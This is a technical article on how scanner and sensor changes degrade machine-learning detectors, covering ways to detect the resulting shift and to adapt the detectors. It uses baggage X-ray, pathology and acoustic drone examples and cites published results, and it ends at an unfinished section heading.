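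Labels are also scarce when people have to make them by hand. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) trained detectors to recognise small drones by their sound near the front line in Ukraine. Only 441 of the about 68,000 labelled recordings in their main training set were of small drones. They list the shortage of labels at new frontline locations as a problem for future work.

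A site average can hide a change in one machine. If five scanners handle equal numbers of bags and each flags 10 percent of them, a fault that halves one scanner's rate lowers the average only to 9 percent, a drop that a change in the luggage could easily cause. If another scanner's rate rises to 15 percent at the same time, the average stays at 10 percent. In Aberdeen, the four affected mammography machines were upgraded at different times, so a curve for the whole site would have shown a staggered rise instead of a single clear jump.

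Wear is even harder to notice because it doesn't happen on a particular date. If a sensing element loses 1 percent of its gain each month, comparing one month with the next will show only a 1 percent change, but after three years the gain will be down by 30 percent. Regular calibration makes wear even harder to see because it restores the brightness but leaves the added noise.

Some automatic monitors have the same weakness. The change detector in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2024) compares new readings with a reference set, and any reading that does not trigger an alarm joins that set. This works for sudden changes, but a slow drift can enter the reference data a little at a time, so later readings look normal. The paper describes gradual shifts as one of the hardest problems in streaming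 data. Comparing readings with a reference set fixed at installation avoids the problem, but it will also flag harmless changes such as a new season.

### Stable AUC, shifting scores

Even a site with plenty of labels can miss a shift if it checks only the AUC. The earlier threshold example used invented numbers, but the experiment by Thiringer and colleagues showed the same problem with real slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, a November 2026 paper on a training method called SPECTRA, cites that experiment as evidence that the AUC can stay stable despite shifts large enough to move patients across a decision threshold.

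The slides came from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital. Each scanner was used on the same glass slides, so differences in patients, tissue preparation or staining cannot explain the results. The team also resized all images to the same resolution. They trained small models on top of each encoder to predict the tumour's grade and whether it tested positive for ER, PR and HER2, three markers that guide treatment. The training slides came from a separate public collection, and the team repeated the training ten times, each with a different random split of those slides.

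AUC was broadly similar across scanners. The main exception was tumour grading, where AUC was lower on the Grundium Ocus20 than on the other scanners with most encoders. A hospital could miss even this difference if it checked only the average AUC across all five scanners.

The scores themselves were much less stable. For each pair of scanners, the team plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on the other. If the scanner made no difference, all the points would lie on the diagonal. For most pairs they deviated from it systematically, while the two Hamamatsu units agreed almost perfectly. Such deviations are a calibration problem. Scores are calibrated when they match true frequencies, so 70 percent of slides with a score of 0.7 should be positive. The plots do not compare scores with true frequencies directly, but if the same slides receive higher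 probabilities on one scanner than on another, at least one of the two sets must be wrong on average.

To see how often this changed the final answer, the team treated the five scanners as five raters of the same slide and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The values ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on ER. Only 8.8 percent of the slides are positive for HER2. If the predictions were positive at that rate too, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that two scans of the same slide received different answers about 10 percent of the time. If half of the predictions were positive, the same kappa would mean disagreement 30 percent of the time.

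The encoders with the strongest AUC results, from the UNI and H-Optimus families, were generally less consistent across scanners than the two CONCH encoders. A hospital that chose an encoder by AUC alone might therefore choose an unstable one. Larger and newer encoders were not reliably more stable either.

### How statistical tests find a shift

Several tests can compare data from two machines without any labels for the objects in them. One approach is to train a classifier to recognise which machine produced each image. The steps are as follows:

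1. Collect equal numbers of images from the two machines.
2. Set some of them aside, keeping all images of the same bag or patient together.
3. Train the classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its error on the images set aside.

If the machines produce indistinguishable data, the classifier can only guess, and its error will be about 50 percent. The proxy A-distance turns this error into a measure of difference:

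d = 2(1 − 2 × error)

The proxy A-distance measures how well a classifier can tell two scanners' images apart, from 0 for guessing to 2 for no mistakes. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) found an average error of about 9 percent between slide scanners, which gives a distance of 2(1 − 2 × 0.09) = 1.64. Some researchers leave out the leading factor of 2 and report this as 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

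Equal numbers matter because a classifier can otherwise get a low error without learning anything. If 90 percent of the images come from one machine, a classifier that always names that machine is wrong only 10 percent of the time, and the distance appears to be 1.6. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) balances the two groups to prevent this. It also divides the data into four parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other three.

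A high distance can have causes other than the hardware. Napoli and Borin compared motion recordings from phones carried on different parts of the body. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.91 when the same people in the same trial carried the phone in another position, and 0.78 between trials with different people and phones but roughly the same position. For the solar panels, a classifier might identify the production line from the image resolution or the type of defect without using any trace of the camera.

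Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not require training a classifier. It starts with a measure of similarity k between two images or their encodings, usually 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k within machine 1 + average k within machine 2 − 2 × average k between machines

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the first machine, 0.64 within the second and 0.50 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. An analyst can test whether chance could explain this result by shuffling the machine labels many times and recalculating the value after each shuffle. If only 1 percent of the shuffles produce a value of 0.24 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

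Another option is to compare only the detector's scores, which is possible even for a commercial detector whose inner workings are secret. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each machine's scores that falls below each possible value and finds the largest gap. In the example of the mammography machine that adds 0.7 to every score, the largest gap is about 27 percentage points. With 100 scores from each machine, a gap of about 19 points is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the test would probably detect the shift.

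With large samples, such tests are sensitive to differences that matter little in practice. *Exploring Methods to Assess Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts in Medical Imaging* (Hinke, 2025) applied several such tests to 44 tissue samples from dogs, each scanned on five machines. The test sets contained roughly 2,600 to 3,500 small image patches per scanner. With 2,800 independent scores per machine, a gap of less than 4 points would be statistically significant. But patches from the same slide resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

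Hinke concludes that MMD may detect shifts that don't affect the detector's task, while tests on the detector's scores depend more on how the detector behaves. Score tests can also miss a shift if a new scanner raises some patients' scores and lowers others', because the overall distribution may stay the same although many individual answers change. Like percentile matching, a score test can't distinguish a new machine from a new mix of patients. Hinke cites a 2024 evaluation by Roschewitz and colleagues in which score tests were less reliable for changes in image acquisition than comparisons of encoded images, though those comparisons depended heavily on the choice of encoder.

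### A detectable difference may do little harm

The effect of a shift depends on whether it moves cases across the detector's decision boundary, and the distance between the data from two machines does not measure this. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, three of the fourteen comparisons between scanner makers showed no loss of performance.

Aubreville tested the connection directly on breast tumour slides from one Dutch hospital, with different patients on each scanner, using a standard detector for dividing cells. The average F1 score was 0.68 on the scanner that supplied the training data and 0.36 on another scanner. Aubreville then trained a classifier to identify the scanner from the features in the detector's last layer. This is meant to make the distance more relevant, because the detector uses those features to make its decision.

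Even so, the distances had almost no correlation with detection performance (0.04). The hardest pair to tell apart was two Hamamatsu models, with a distance of 0.57 on the scale from 0 to 1, yet a detector trained on one of them, the XR, had an F1 score of 0.19 on the other. The easiest pair to tell apart had a distance of 0.95, but the detector's F1 score there was higher, at 0.39.

The drone study contains a more favourable case. Vilhurin and colleagues used two types of microphone. The first hung on communication towers, 10 to 40 metres up, and recorded aircraft and large drones. The second stood about a metre above the ground near the front line, and its recordings included the small drones that the detector had to find. A classifier trained to identify the microphone from background noise reached an AUC of 0.9999 on the validation recordings and 0.97 on later test recordings. With the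 team's improved training setup, the classifier's AUC on the test recordings fell to 0.69.

The team nevertheless expected that the remaining difference would not significantly affect detection in this setting. In a map of the network's features, background noise from the two microphones formed partly separate groups, but both groups were clearly separate from the sounds of drones and aircraft. With that separation, the detector can label noise from either microphone correctly. Despite the microphones' differences, adding the tower recordings to the training data raised the F1 score for small drones on the test recordings from 17 to 50, before any of the team's other improvements.

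This is limited evidence about the microphones because they stood in different places and recorded different surroundings. The classifier may have recognised wind on a tower or voices on the ground instead of the hardware. The tower recordings contain no small drones, so the study doesn't show how well the detector would find them with the tower microphone. The expectation of little harm is based on the map of features, not on an experiment that changed only the microphone.

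A detector can also fail when the measured difference between datasets is small. The sounds of interest appeared almost unchanged between the winter validation set and the spring test set, based on measures of how separately the recordings cluster. But one version of the improved detector found 95 percent of small drones in winter and only 68 percent in spring. The spring recordings came from new places and only from active combat zones, and the measures apparently did not capture whatever made these drones harder to detect.

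### A machine fault can look like a harmless shift

Once a test has detected a change, someone has to decide whether to adapt the detector or repair the machine. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues studied this choice for a steel mill, using 10,000 readings from a simulator based on measurements from a real factory. The mill presses steel strip through four sets of rolls, while sensors record measurements such as motor current, torque and force. The harmless shift in these data is a change to another steel product rather than a new sensor, but the difficulty is the same because a new product and a failing bearing both change the distribution of the readings.

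Four standard anomaly detectors trained on the most common product all tended to flag both the three rarer products and a simulated bearing failure. An operator therefore could not tell from an alarm whether the product had changed or a bearing was failing. A separate change detector found each switch within 10 to 50 readings, but it could not identify the cause either.

Automatic adaptation makes this more dangerous, because a system that adapts to every detected change may learn the broken bearing's readings as normal and stop raising alarms. The team therefore let the model adapt but showed an engineer how its use of each sensor had changed, using SHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributes to a prediction. When the model adapted to the failure, the contributions of motor current and torque at the second set of rolls changed markedly. An expert had already named current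 and torque as the most important signs of bearing wear.

The engineer still makes the final decision and also considers the raw readings and recent repairs. An automatic change detector that the team applied to the SHAP values raised alarms for two other sets of rolls, and these were probably false. The evidence comes from one simulated fault that began suddenly in a known place, whereas many real parts wear out slowly.

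A clinic or checkpoint that corrects a detector's scores automatically can also hide the shift. Percentile matching, for example, would keep a baggage detector's alarm rate constant even while the scanner's X-ray tube was failing and the detector was missing more knives.

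## Can a detector be trained to ignore which machine it is on?

A new threshold acts only on a detector's final scores, but training can also change its features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image and uses to identify what the image shows. If the features contained no information about which machine produced the image but still separated knives from umbrellas, one detector might work on both machines. Adversarial alignment is the best-known way to train such features. It needs labelled images from the source machine and unlabelled images from the target machine. An airport can collect the unlabelled images by recording bags as they pass through the target machine.

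### Training against a second network

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, combine three networks. A feature extractor turns each image into features. A label predictor turns the features into an answer, and in an object detector this is the detection head, which outputs boxes and classes. A domain classifier uses the same features to estimate which machine the image came from. Each round of training has five steps:

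1. The feature extractor processes images from both machines.
2. The detection head makes predictions for the source images, and comparing these with the labels gives the detection loss, L_y.
3. The domain classifier predicts the machine for every image, and its mistakes give the domain loss, L_d.
4. The detection head and the domain classifier each adjust their weights to reduce their own loss.
5. The feature extractor adjusts its weights to reduce the detection loss and increase the domain loss.

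Standard training software moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so step 5 needs a small trick. Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes. The joint objective is

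E = L_y − λ · L_d

The feature extractor and the detection head minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding which machine produced an image. If λ is 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the feature extractor can satisfy the objective by giving every image the same features, which contain no information about the machine or the bag. Engineers discard the domain classifier after training.

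In a small test, Ganin and colleagues drew 300 labelled points in two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and rotated a second, unlabelled set by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the original points accurately but made mistakes on the rotated ones. The adversarial version classified both sets perfectly. The two classes were equally common in each set, which made the task easier than many real ones.

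The method can't help if the recorded data are too simple to show which machine produced them. In the earlier example of a target machine with a stronger amplifier, a reading of 0.66 meant glass on the target machine and dense metal on the source machine. If that number were the only input, the feature extractor would have to give both objects the same features. With real images, the unlabelled target data include examples of the new machine's noise texture, which the source data lack. The feature extractor can use this texture to recognise the machine and correct for it, then leave the texture out of the features.

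### A bound on the error

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the error of a classifier h on the target satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε*

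Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error on the source. Two classifiers of the type in use may disagree more often on one domain than on the other. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all such pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, ε*, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of this type can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches ε*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d gives the bound.

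Suppose the source error is 3 percent, d is 0.4 and ε* is 2 percent. The target error is then at most 25 percent. If alignment reduced d to 0 and changed nothing else, the limit would fall to 5 percent. But alignment changes the features, so it can also change ε*, which depends on them.

Zhao and colleagues use points on a line to show how badly this can go. The source points lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. The target points lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A single rule, "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", makes no mistakes on either domain. If a feature extractor adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point, both domains cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so d is 0. But the upper half is now class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each position in exactly one domain,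 so ε* rises from 0 to 100 percent.

The training objective doesn't rule out this outcome, because the target images have no labels to reveal it. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) say that all the adversarial methods they know of share this problem, and that guaranteeing the right alignment is an open question.

Object detectors also do not meet the conditions of the bound. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, point out that a detector returns a set of boxes instead of one answer, and that mAP depends on the ranking of all the boxes. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them, so any change to the features also changes the classifier's input. If the first stage proposes no region around a knife, improving the second stage cannot recover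 it. The bound is therefore a reason to try alignment on a detector, but it does not guarantee the result.

### Whole images and single objects

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, adapted the method to a two-stage detector. Faster R-CNN computes a feature map for the whole image, proposes regions, and then classifies each region and refines its box. The adapted version adds two domain classifiers, each behind a gradient reversal layer.

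The first works on the whole image but makes a separate prediction at every position of the feature map, so in effect it evaluates small patches. This targets differences in style, scale or lighting. It also provides many training examples per image, which helps because only a few large images fit in each training step.

The second works on the feature vector of each proposed region, and targets differences in the appearance and size of single objects. A further penalty applies when the two classifiers disagree about the machine. For region j in image i, it is the distance between the average of the patch predictions and the region's own prediction:

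L_consistency = Σ | average patch prediction for image i − prediction for region j |

The penalty is meant to make the region proposals less dependent on the domain. It is needed because only source images have labelled boxes showing where objects are.

Chen and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the same image representation should give the same boxes and classes in both domains. A hardware shift usually violates this assumption for the recorded image, as the amplifier example showed. The assumption can still hold for the features, but only if the extractor has already correctly undone the machine's effect, which is much of what the training has to achieve.

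Matching whole images too closely can also do harm. The survey *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) describes a source image with one object and a target image with several. Their overall features should differ, and forcing them to match would make the features less accurate. To avoid this, *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* (2018) uses a domain classifier to align the two domains strictly in the network's early layers, which respond to small details such as edges and texture. In the late layers, which describe the whole image, it puts most of the weight on images that already resemble those of the other domain.

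A focal loss concentrates the alignment on images whose domain is hard to tell. It multiplies each image's domain loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the domain classifier gives to the correct domain and γ is a chosen number. With γ = 2, an image whose domain is hard to tell (p = 0.5) has a weight of 0.25. An image whose domain is easy to tell (p = 0.95) has a weight of 0.0025, so training does little to align it.

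This division seems well suited to some hardware shifts. A difference in noise or sharpness affects small details everywhere, and strict alignment of the early layers can address it without forcing a full suitcase to resemble an empty one. But if a scanner greatly changes the look of every image, all its images would be easy to recognise as coming from that scanner, and the weak alignment would give them little weight even though they need it most.

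### When a machine changes each material differently

These domain classifiers all ignore an object's class, although X-ray machines can alter the appearance of different materials by different amounts. A scanner estimates an object's material from R, the ratio of the logarithms of the object's low-energy and high-energy transmissions. Suppose half the objects are 1 cm pieces of a lighter material and the other half are 4 cm pieces of a heavier one. On the target machine, the low-energy sensing elements have lost 10 percent of their gain, and calibration has not corrected the loss.

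| Object | R on source machine | R on target machine | Target value after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin piece, lighter material | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| Thick piece, heavier material | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.20 |

Both materials have a high-energy coefficient of 0.50 per cm, and their low-energy coefficients are 0.60 and 0.65 per cm. The loss of gain affects the thin piece more, so the order of the two objects reverses. Shifting and stretching the target values makes the two distributions identical, so a domain classifier could no longer identify the machine, but every target object now has the value of the wrong material. A real detector also uses shape, so a complete swap is unlikely. The danger is greater for objects that it distinguishes mainly by colour, such as glass and plastic bottles of similar shape.

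Tao and colleagues designed their Perturbation Suppression Network (PSN) to handle endogenous shift, which they attribute mainly to two types of perturbation, one that depends on the object's category and one that does not. PSN uses local prototype alignment for the category-dependent type and global adversarial learning for the category-independent type.

A prototype is the average feature vector of one class in one domain. In its simplest form, prototype alignment adds the squared distance between matching prototypes to the training loss:

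L_prototype = Σ_k ‖c_k(source) − c_k(target)‖²

where c_k is the prototype of class k. In the example, this would pull the thin pieces from 1.41 towards 1.20 and the thick pieces from 1.35 towards 1.30, which is the correct pairing.

The target prototypes are hard to compute because the target images have no labels. A common solution is to use the detector's own predictions as labels. In the example, a detector trained on the source machine would place the boundary between the materials at about 1.25. Both target values lie above it, so the detector would label every target object as the heavier material, and there would be no prototype for the lighter one. Class-wise alignment therefore works best when the detector already recognises most objects on the new machine, and least well when the shift is severe.

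### Results on three baggage scanners

On the three-machine EDS benchmark, Heidari and colleagues report an average mAP over the six transfers of 52.5 for Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, 53.5 for strong-weak alignment and 54.8 for PSN. The gain over an unadapted detector depends on which of the two reported baselines it is measured against.

| Method | Average mAP | Gain over the baseline of 40.2 | Gain over the baseline of 49.6 |
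|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN | 52.5 | 12 | 3 |
| Strong-weak alignment | 53.5 | 13 | 4 |
| PSN | 54.8 | 15 | 5 |

The smaller gains are probably more accurate, because the baseline of 49.6 most likely comes from Tao's paper, like the other scores. These gains are useful, though the unadapted YOLOv8 did about as well as PSN.

PSN's lead of 1.2 points over strong-weak alignment, its closest rival, is small but fairly consistent. PSN scored higher in all six transfers and all ten object classes. Against the best rival in each transfer, which varied, it led by 1.1 to 2.0 points in three transfers and by 0.1 to 0.3 in the other three. The six transfers reuse the same three machines, so they are not independent tests. Tao's group also designed both the benchmark and PSN, and developers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Repeated training runs would help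 show how much of the lead is due to chance.

The results by class slightly support the idea behind PSN. Its largest leads over strong-weak alignment were 3.3 points for glass bottles and 2.9 for other devices, while it led by only 0.6 for plastic bottles and 0.1 for umbrellas. That is roughly what one would expect if the machines changed dense objects more than light ones. Knives fit the pattern less well, since PSN led by only 0.9 points.

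None of these three methods helped much with knives. Average precision for knives was 16.5 without adaptation, 15.4 with Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, 17.3 with strong-weak alignment and 18.2 with PSN. By comparison, PSN raised the score for pressurised containers from 44.8 to 54.0. If PSN relies on predicted classes for its target prototypes, its small gain on knives is unsurprising, because a detector this bad at finding knives would produce a poor prototype for them.

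The choice of training machine still mattered after adaptation. On machine 2, PSN scored 54.9 when its labelled images came from machine 3, but 48.3 when they came from machine 1. On machine 1, it scored 58.6 when they came from machine 3, but 51.4 when they came from machine 2. If the features had lost all effects of the machine and the three training sets were equally informative, the two scores on each test machine would be about equal. So the mismatch that remained between machines probably lowered scores by several points, although differences between the training sets could explain some of the gap.

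There is less evidence about DML-Net, another network for baggage images. According to *CRaFT-XDet*, it combines "dual-mode learning" with adversarial alignment of prototypes across OPIXray, SIXray and HiXray, and reduces the differences between these domains. But these datasets have few classes in common, so even a large improvement across them would be weak evidence that the network can handle a change of scanner.

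### Making features independent of device and time

Alignment does not require a second network. For gas sensors, Yan and colleagues proposed maximum independence domain adaptation in 2016. It describes the background of each sample with a vector d, which records the device and the time of measurement. It then looks for new features z that vary a great deal between samples but don't depend on d:

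maximise μ · variance(z) − dependence(z, d)

The variance term, weighted by μ, prevents the useless solution in which all samples have the same features. The dependence term is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares how similar samples are in z with how similar they are in d. A standard matrix calculation gives the best solution directly, so there are no competing networks to balance.

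The method can handle gradual drift because d can include time as a continuous number. With most adversarial methods, an engineer would have to split the data into periods and treat each as a separate domain, which discards the order of events within a period.

Yan and colleagues also append d to the sensor readings before the calculation, which allows a different offset for each device and time. The same reading can then lead to different features. For example, the earlier sensor produced 10 units of signal per part per million when new and 5 units a few years later. A reading of 50 has a logarithm of 1.70. Subtracting log 10 for the new sensor gives 0.70, or 5 parts per million, and subtracting log 5 for the older one gives 1.00, or 10 parts per million. Without the offset, both concentrations would give the same feature. A baggage detector could receive the same kind of information, since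 an airport knows which scanner produced each image.

With the paper's kernels for d and z, the dependence term amounts to the sum of squared covariances between the new features and the entries of d. It is zero if every feature has the same average on each device and no straight-line trend over time. The term could still be zero if a device adds noise without changing the average, so the method enforces a weaker condition than independence.

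Yan and colleagues report that the method worked on two gas-sensor datasets and one from spectrometers, which differ from one instrument to another in similar ways. However, it attributes any lasting change in the average reading to the background. If a factory really emitted twice as much gas in later years, the method could remove the increase as if it were drift.

### When threats are more common at one site

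Adversarial alignment has the same weakness when one class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose 1 percent of bags contain a threat at the first site and 5 percent at the second. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both sites, the detector must flag the same share of bags, q, at both. Its error rate at a site is at least the difference between q and the true share of threats, so

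error at site 1 + error at site 2 ≥ |q − 1%| + |q − 5%| ≥ 4 percentage points

No choice of q avoids this. If the detector makes no mistakes at the first site, its error at the second is at least 4 percent. A result by Wu and colleagues gives the same bound.

Four points matter a great deal when threats are rare. Among 10,000 bags at each site, 100 contain a threat at the first site and 500 at the second. A detector that is perfect at the first site flags 100 bags at both, so it misses at least 400 of the 500 threats at the second, a sensitivity of at most 20 percent. Staff could lower the threshold until it flagged 500 bags there, but the training does not ensure that the additional 400 would be the ones with threats.

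The reverse case is less dangerous. A detector that is perfect at the second site flags 500 bags at the first, where only 100 contain a threat. At least 400 of those flags are false alarms, but the detector could still find every threat.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers incomplete alignment:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

D_labels is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sites' class frequencies, and D_features is the same quantity for their features. The limit applies if D_labels is at least as large as D_features. With perfect alignment and threat rates of 1 and 5 percent, the formula gives only about 0.5 points, while direct counting gives 4, so the formula is correct but loose here. The limit still applies if each machine has its own feature extractor. *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (2020) derives a similar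 limit for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag the rest.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem arises in practice. They trained adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose sharply within the first ten training iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. Someone adapting a detector to a new scanner could measure only the source accuracy, because the target images have no labels, and might train far past the peak in target accuracy.

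Still, the objection is weaker when alignment is imperfect. If the flagged shares at the two sites can differ by up to δ, the errors must sum to at least 4 points minus δ, so a perfect detector becomes possible once δ reaches 4 points. At that level, a domain classifier that receives equal numbers of bags from both sites could be right only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Few real networks are likely to match the sites more closely than that. Differences in how often threats appear become a serious obstacle when they are large, for example when nearly every training bag contains a threat and hardly any real one does.

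Popular benchmarks avoid such differences. Sigman, Spell and colleagues (2020), in *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats*, note that one driving test of Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN used bad-weather images made by altering the clear ones, so the objects were the same in both domains. Heidari and colleagues chose EDS partly because its classes are balanced. Alignment probably works better on these benchmarks than it would at two airports with different passengers.

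### Taking class frequencies into account

Sigman and colleagues worked with two sets of baggage scans in which threats appeared at extremely different rates. Contractors for the US Transportation Security Administration had packed and scanned the bags in the first set, all of which contained a threat. The second set held many unlabelled scans from working checkpoints, and the researchers assumed that none of these contained a threat. The assumption is nearly true, since the agency found 4,432 firearms in carry-on bags in 2019 among roughly a billion passengers.

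The researchers first trained a detector simply by treating the checkpoint scans as examples without threats. It raised no false alarms on the checkpoint scans set aside for testing, but probably because it had learned to recognise checkpoint scans and suppress every alarm on them, which would make it useless against a real weapon. The researchers list possible clues it could have used, including noise at the edges of the images, traces of the individual prototype scanners used for the packed bags, and the close spacing of bags at a real checkpoint.

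Their solution follows from a formula for what the target features should look like:

P_target(features) = Σ_c P_source(features | class c) · P_target(class c)

If the target contains no threats, only the background term remains. The researchers therefore masked the threats in the packed bags and aligned only the background with the checkpoint scans. They counted a proposed region as background if it had less than 1 percent overlap with a labelled threat.

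On packed bags set aside for testing, average precision for knives rose from 83.2 to 83.9 on one vendor's scans and from 89.4 to 91.4 on another's. For guns, it rose from 93.1 to 95.5 and from 98.5 to 98.6, respectively. These gains don't show whether the method works on checkpoint scans, because the packed bags belong to the source domain. The group withheld the checkpoint false alarm rates for reasons of national security. Aligning only the background can correct hardware differences that affect the whole image, but if the checkpoint scanner changes how dense metal appears, scans without weapons provide little evidence of it.

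When the class frequencies in the target are unknown, they must be estimated from the data. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues weight each class by its target frequency divided by its source frequency, then align the target features with the weighted source features. If threats are five times as common in the target, each source threat counts five times, and the two distributions can match without making any threat's features resemble those of harmless items.

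The weights come from the detector's own predictions. Suppose tests on the source show a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, and the detector flags 5.9 percent of target bags. If p is the share of target bags with a threat, then

0.80 p + 0.02 (1 − p) = 0.059

and p is 5 percent. With 1 percent of threats in the source, the weight for threats is 5. With more than two classes, the same reasoning leads to a system of equations, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve approximately to avoid unstable or negative weights. They report better results than the unweighted methods, especially when the class frequencies differ greatly.

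The calculation assumes that the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, a condition the paper calls generalised label shift. A new scanner can break this condition. Suppose threats remain at 1 percent of bags, but the scanner raises the false alarm rate from 2 to 5 percent. The detector then flags 5.75 percent of the bags, and the formula gives a threat rate of 4.8 percent because it still uses the old false alarm rate. Training would then count each source threat almost five times and push the features of harmless target bags towards those of threats. An airport could notice the error if it had an independent estimate of its threat rate, for example from searching random bags by hand.

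Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the frequencies by relaxing the alignment, requiring only that no kind of feature be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. The two domains no longer have to match, but the source must include every kind of feature found in the target. The value of β must be at least 4 if threats rise from 1 percent of the source to 5 percent of the target, but only about 0.04 if they fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. A larger β permits larger differences in frequency but weakens the guarantee, because the bound can multiply the source error by up to 1 + β.

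Training on data in which threats are too common is therefore safer than training on data in which they are too rare. Baggage researchers often use data with too high a share of threats anyway, because packing threats into bags is easier than waiting for them to appear at a checkpoint.

Other researchers have stopped trying to make all domains look alike. *Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling* (2025) addresses models that must adapt to one unlabelled domain after another, as a detector might when its scanner is upgraded repeatedly. It keeps separate prototypes for each domain, so a knife can have one typical appearance on the old scanner and another on the new one. The paper's reason for this is that invariant features can cause large joint errors.

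## Can the detector be retrained on the new machine's data?

Adversarial alignment uses unlabelled images from the new machine only to make their features similar to those of images from the original machine. Self-training uses the new images as training examples, with a detector's own predictions as labels. This takes little work beyond recording the images, but the detector can learn to repeat its own mistakes. Labels made by people largely avoid that problem, but the work required depends on how many labels the detector needs.

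### A teacher and a student

The usual form of self-training works with two copies of one detector, a teacher that labels the target images and a student that trains on those labels:

1. Both copies start with the same weights, usually from training on labelled source images.
2. The teacher predicts boxes and classes for a target image after a weak alteration, such as flipping or rescaling.
3. The student receives the same image after strong alterations, such as changed colours, blur or erased patches, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's.
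4. The student also trains on source images with their true labels.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The last step is a running average:

θ_teacher ← α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

With α = 0.999, for example, the influence of each version of the student on the teacher halves about every 690 steps. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) describes the teacher as essentially an ensemble of the student's successive versions. Averaging makes the teacher steadier than the student, so engineers normally keep the teacher when training ends.

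The image is altered differently for the student and the teacher because their predictions on the same image would be almost identical from the start, leaving the student little to learn. When part of a bottle is erased or its colour is changed in the student's image, the student has to learn to match the teacher's prediction from the remaining features.

Older versions turn the teacher's predictions into hard pseudo-labels. Every box that scores above a threshold, often 0.8, counts as a true object, and everything else counts as background. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, use soft targets instead. If the teacher gives a box a score q and the student gives it p, the loss is

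L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A possible knife with a score of 0.6 then pulls the student towards 0.6. A hard label would have pulled it towards 0.

Their method, ALDI++, also changes the first phase of training, called burn-in, in which the detector sees only source images. The first pseudo-labels can only be as good as the detector that makes them, so Kay and colleagues strongly alter the images and average the detector's weights during burn-in. Compared with no burn-in, this raised mAP by 4.7 points and cut training time to a tenth.

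They measured these effects on street photographs, with clear images as the source and versions with simulated fog as the target:

| Change to self-training | mAP without it | mAP with it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes and erased patches in the student's target images | 52.6 | 63.1 |
| Source images in every training step | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Soft targets instead of hard labels | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Adversarial alignment in addition | 63.7 | 63.9 |

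The strong alterations matter most. Without them, self-training scored below 59.1, the score of a detector trained only on source images. The advantage of soft targets is no larger than the variation between training runs, but they also remove the need to choose a threshold. Fog is an environmental shift, so these effects may be larger or smaller for a new scanner.

### How errors reinforce themselves

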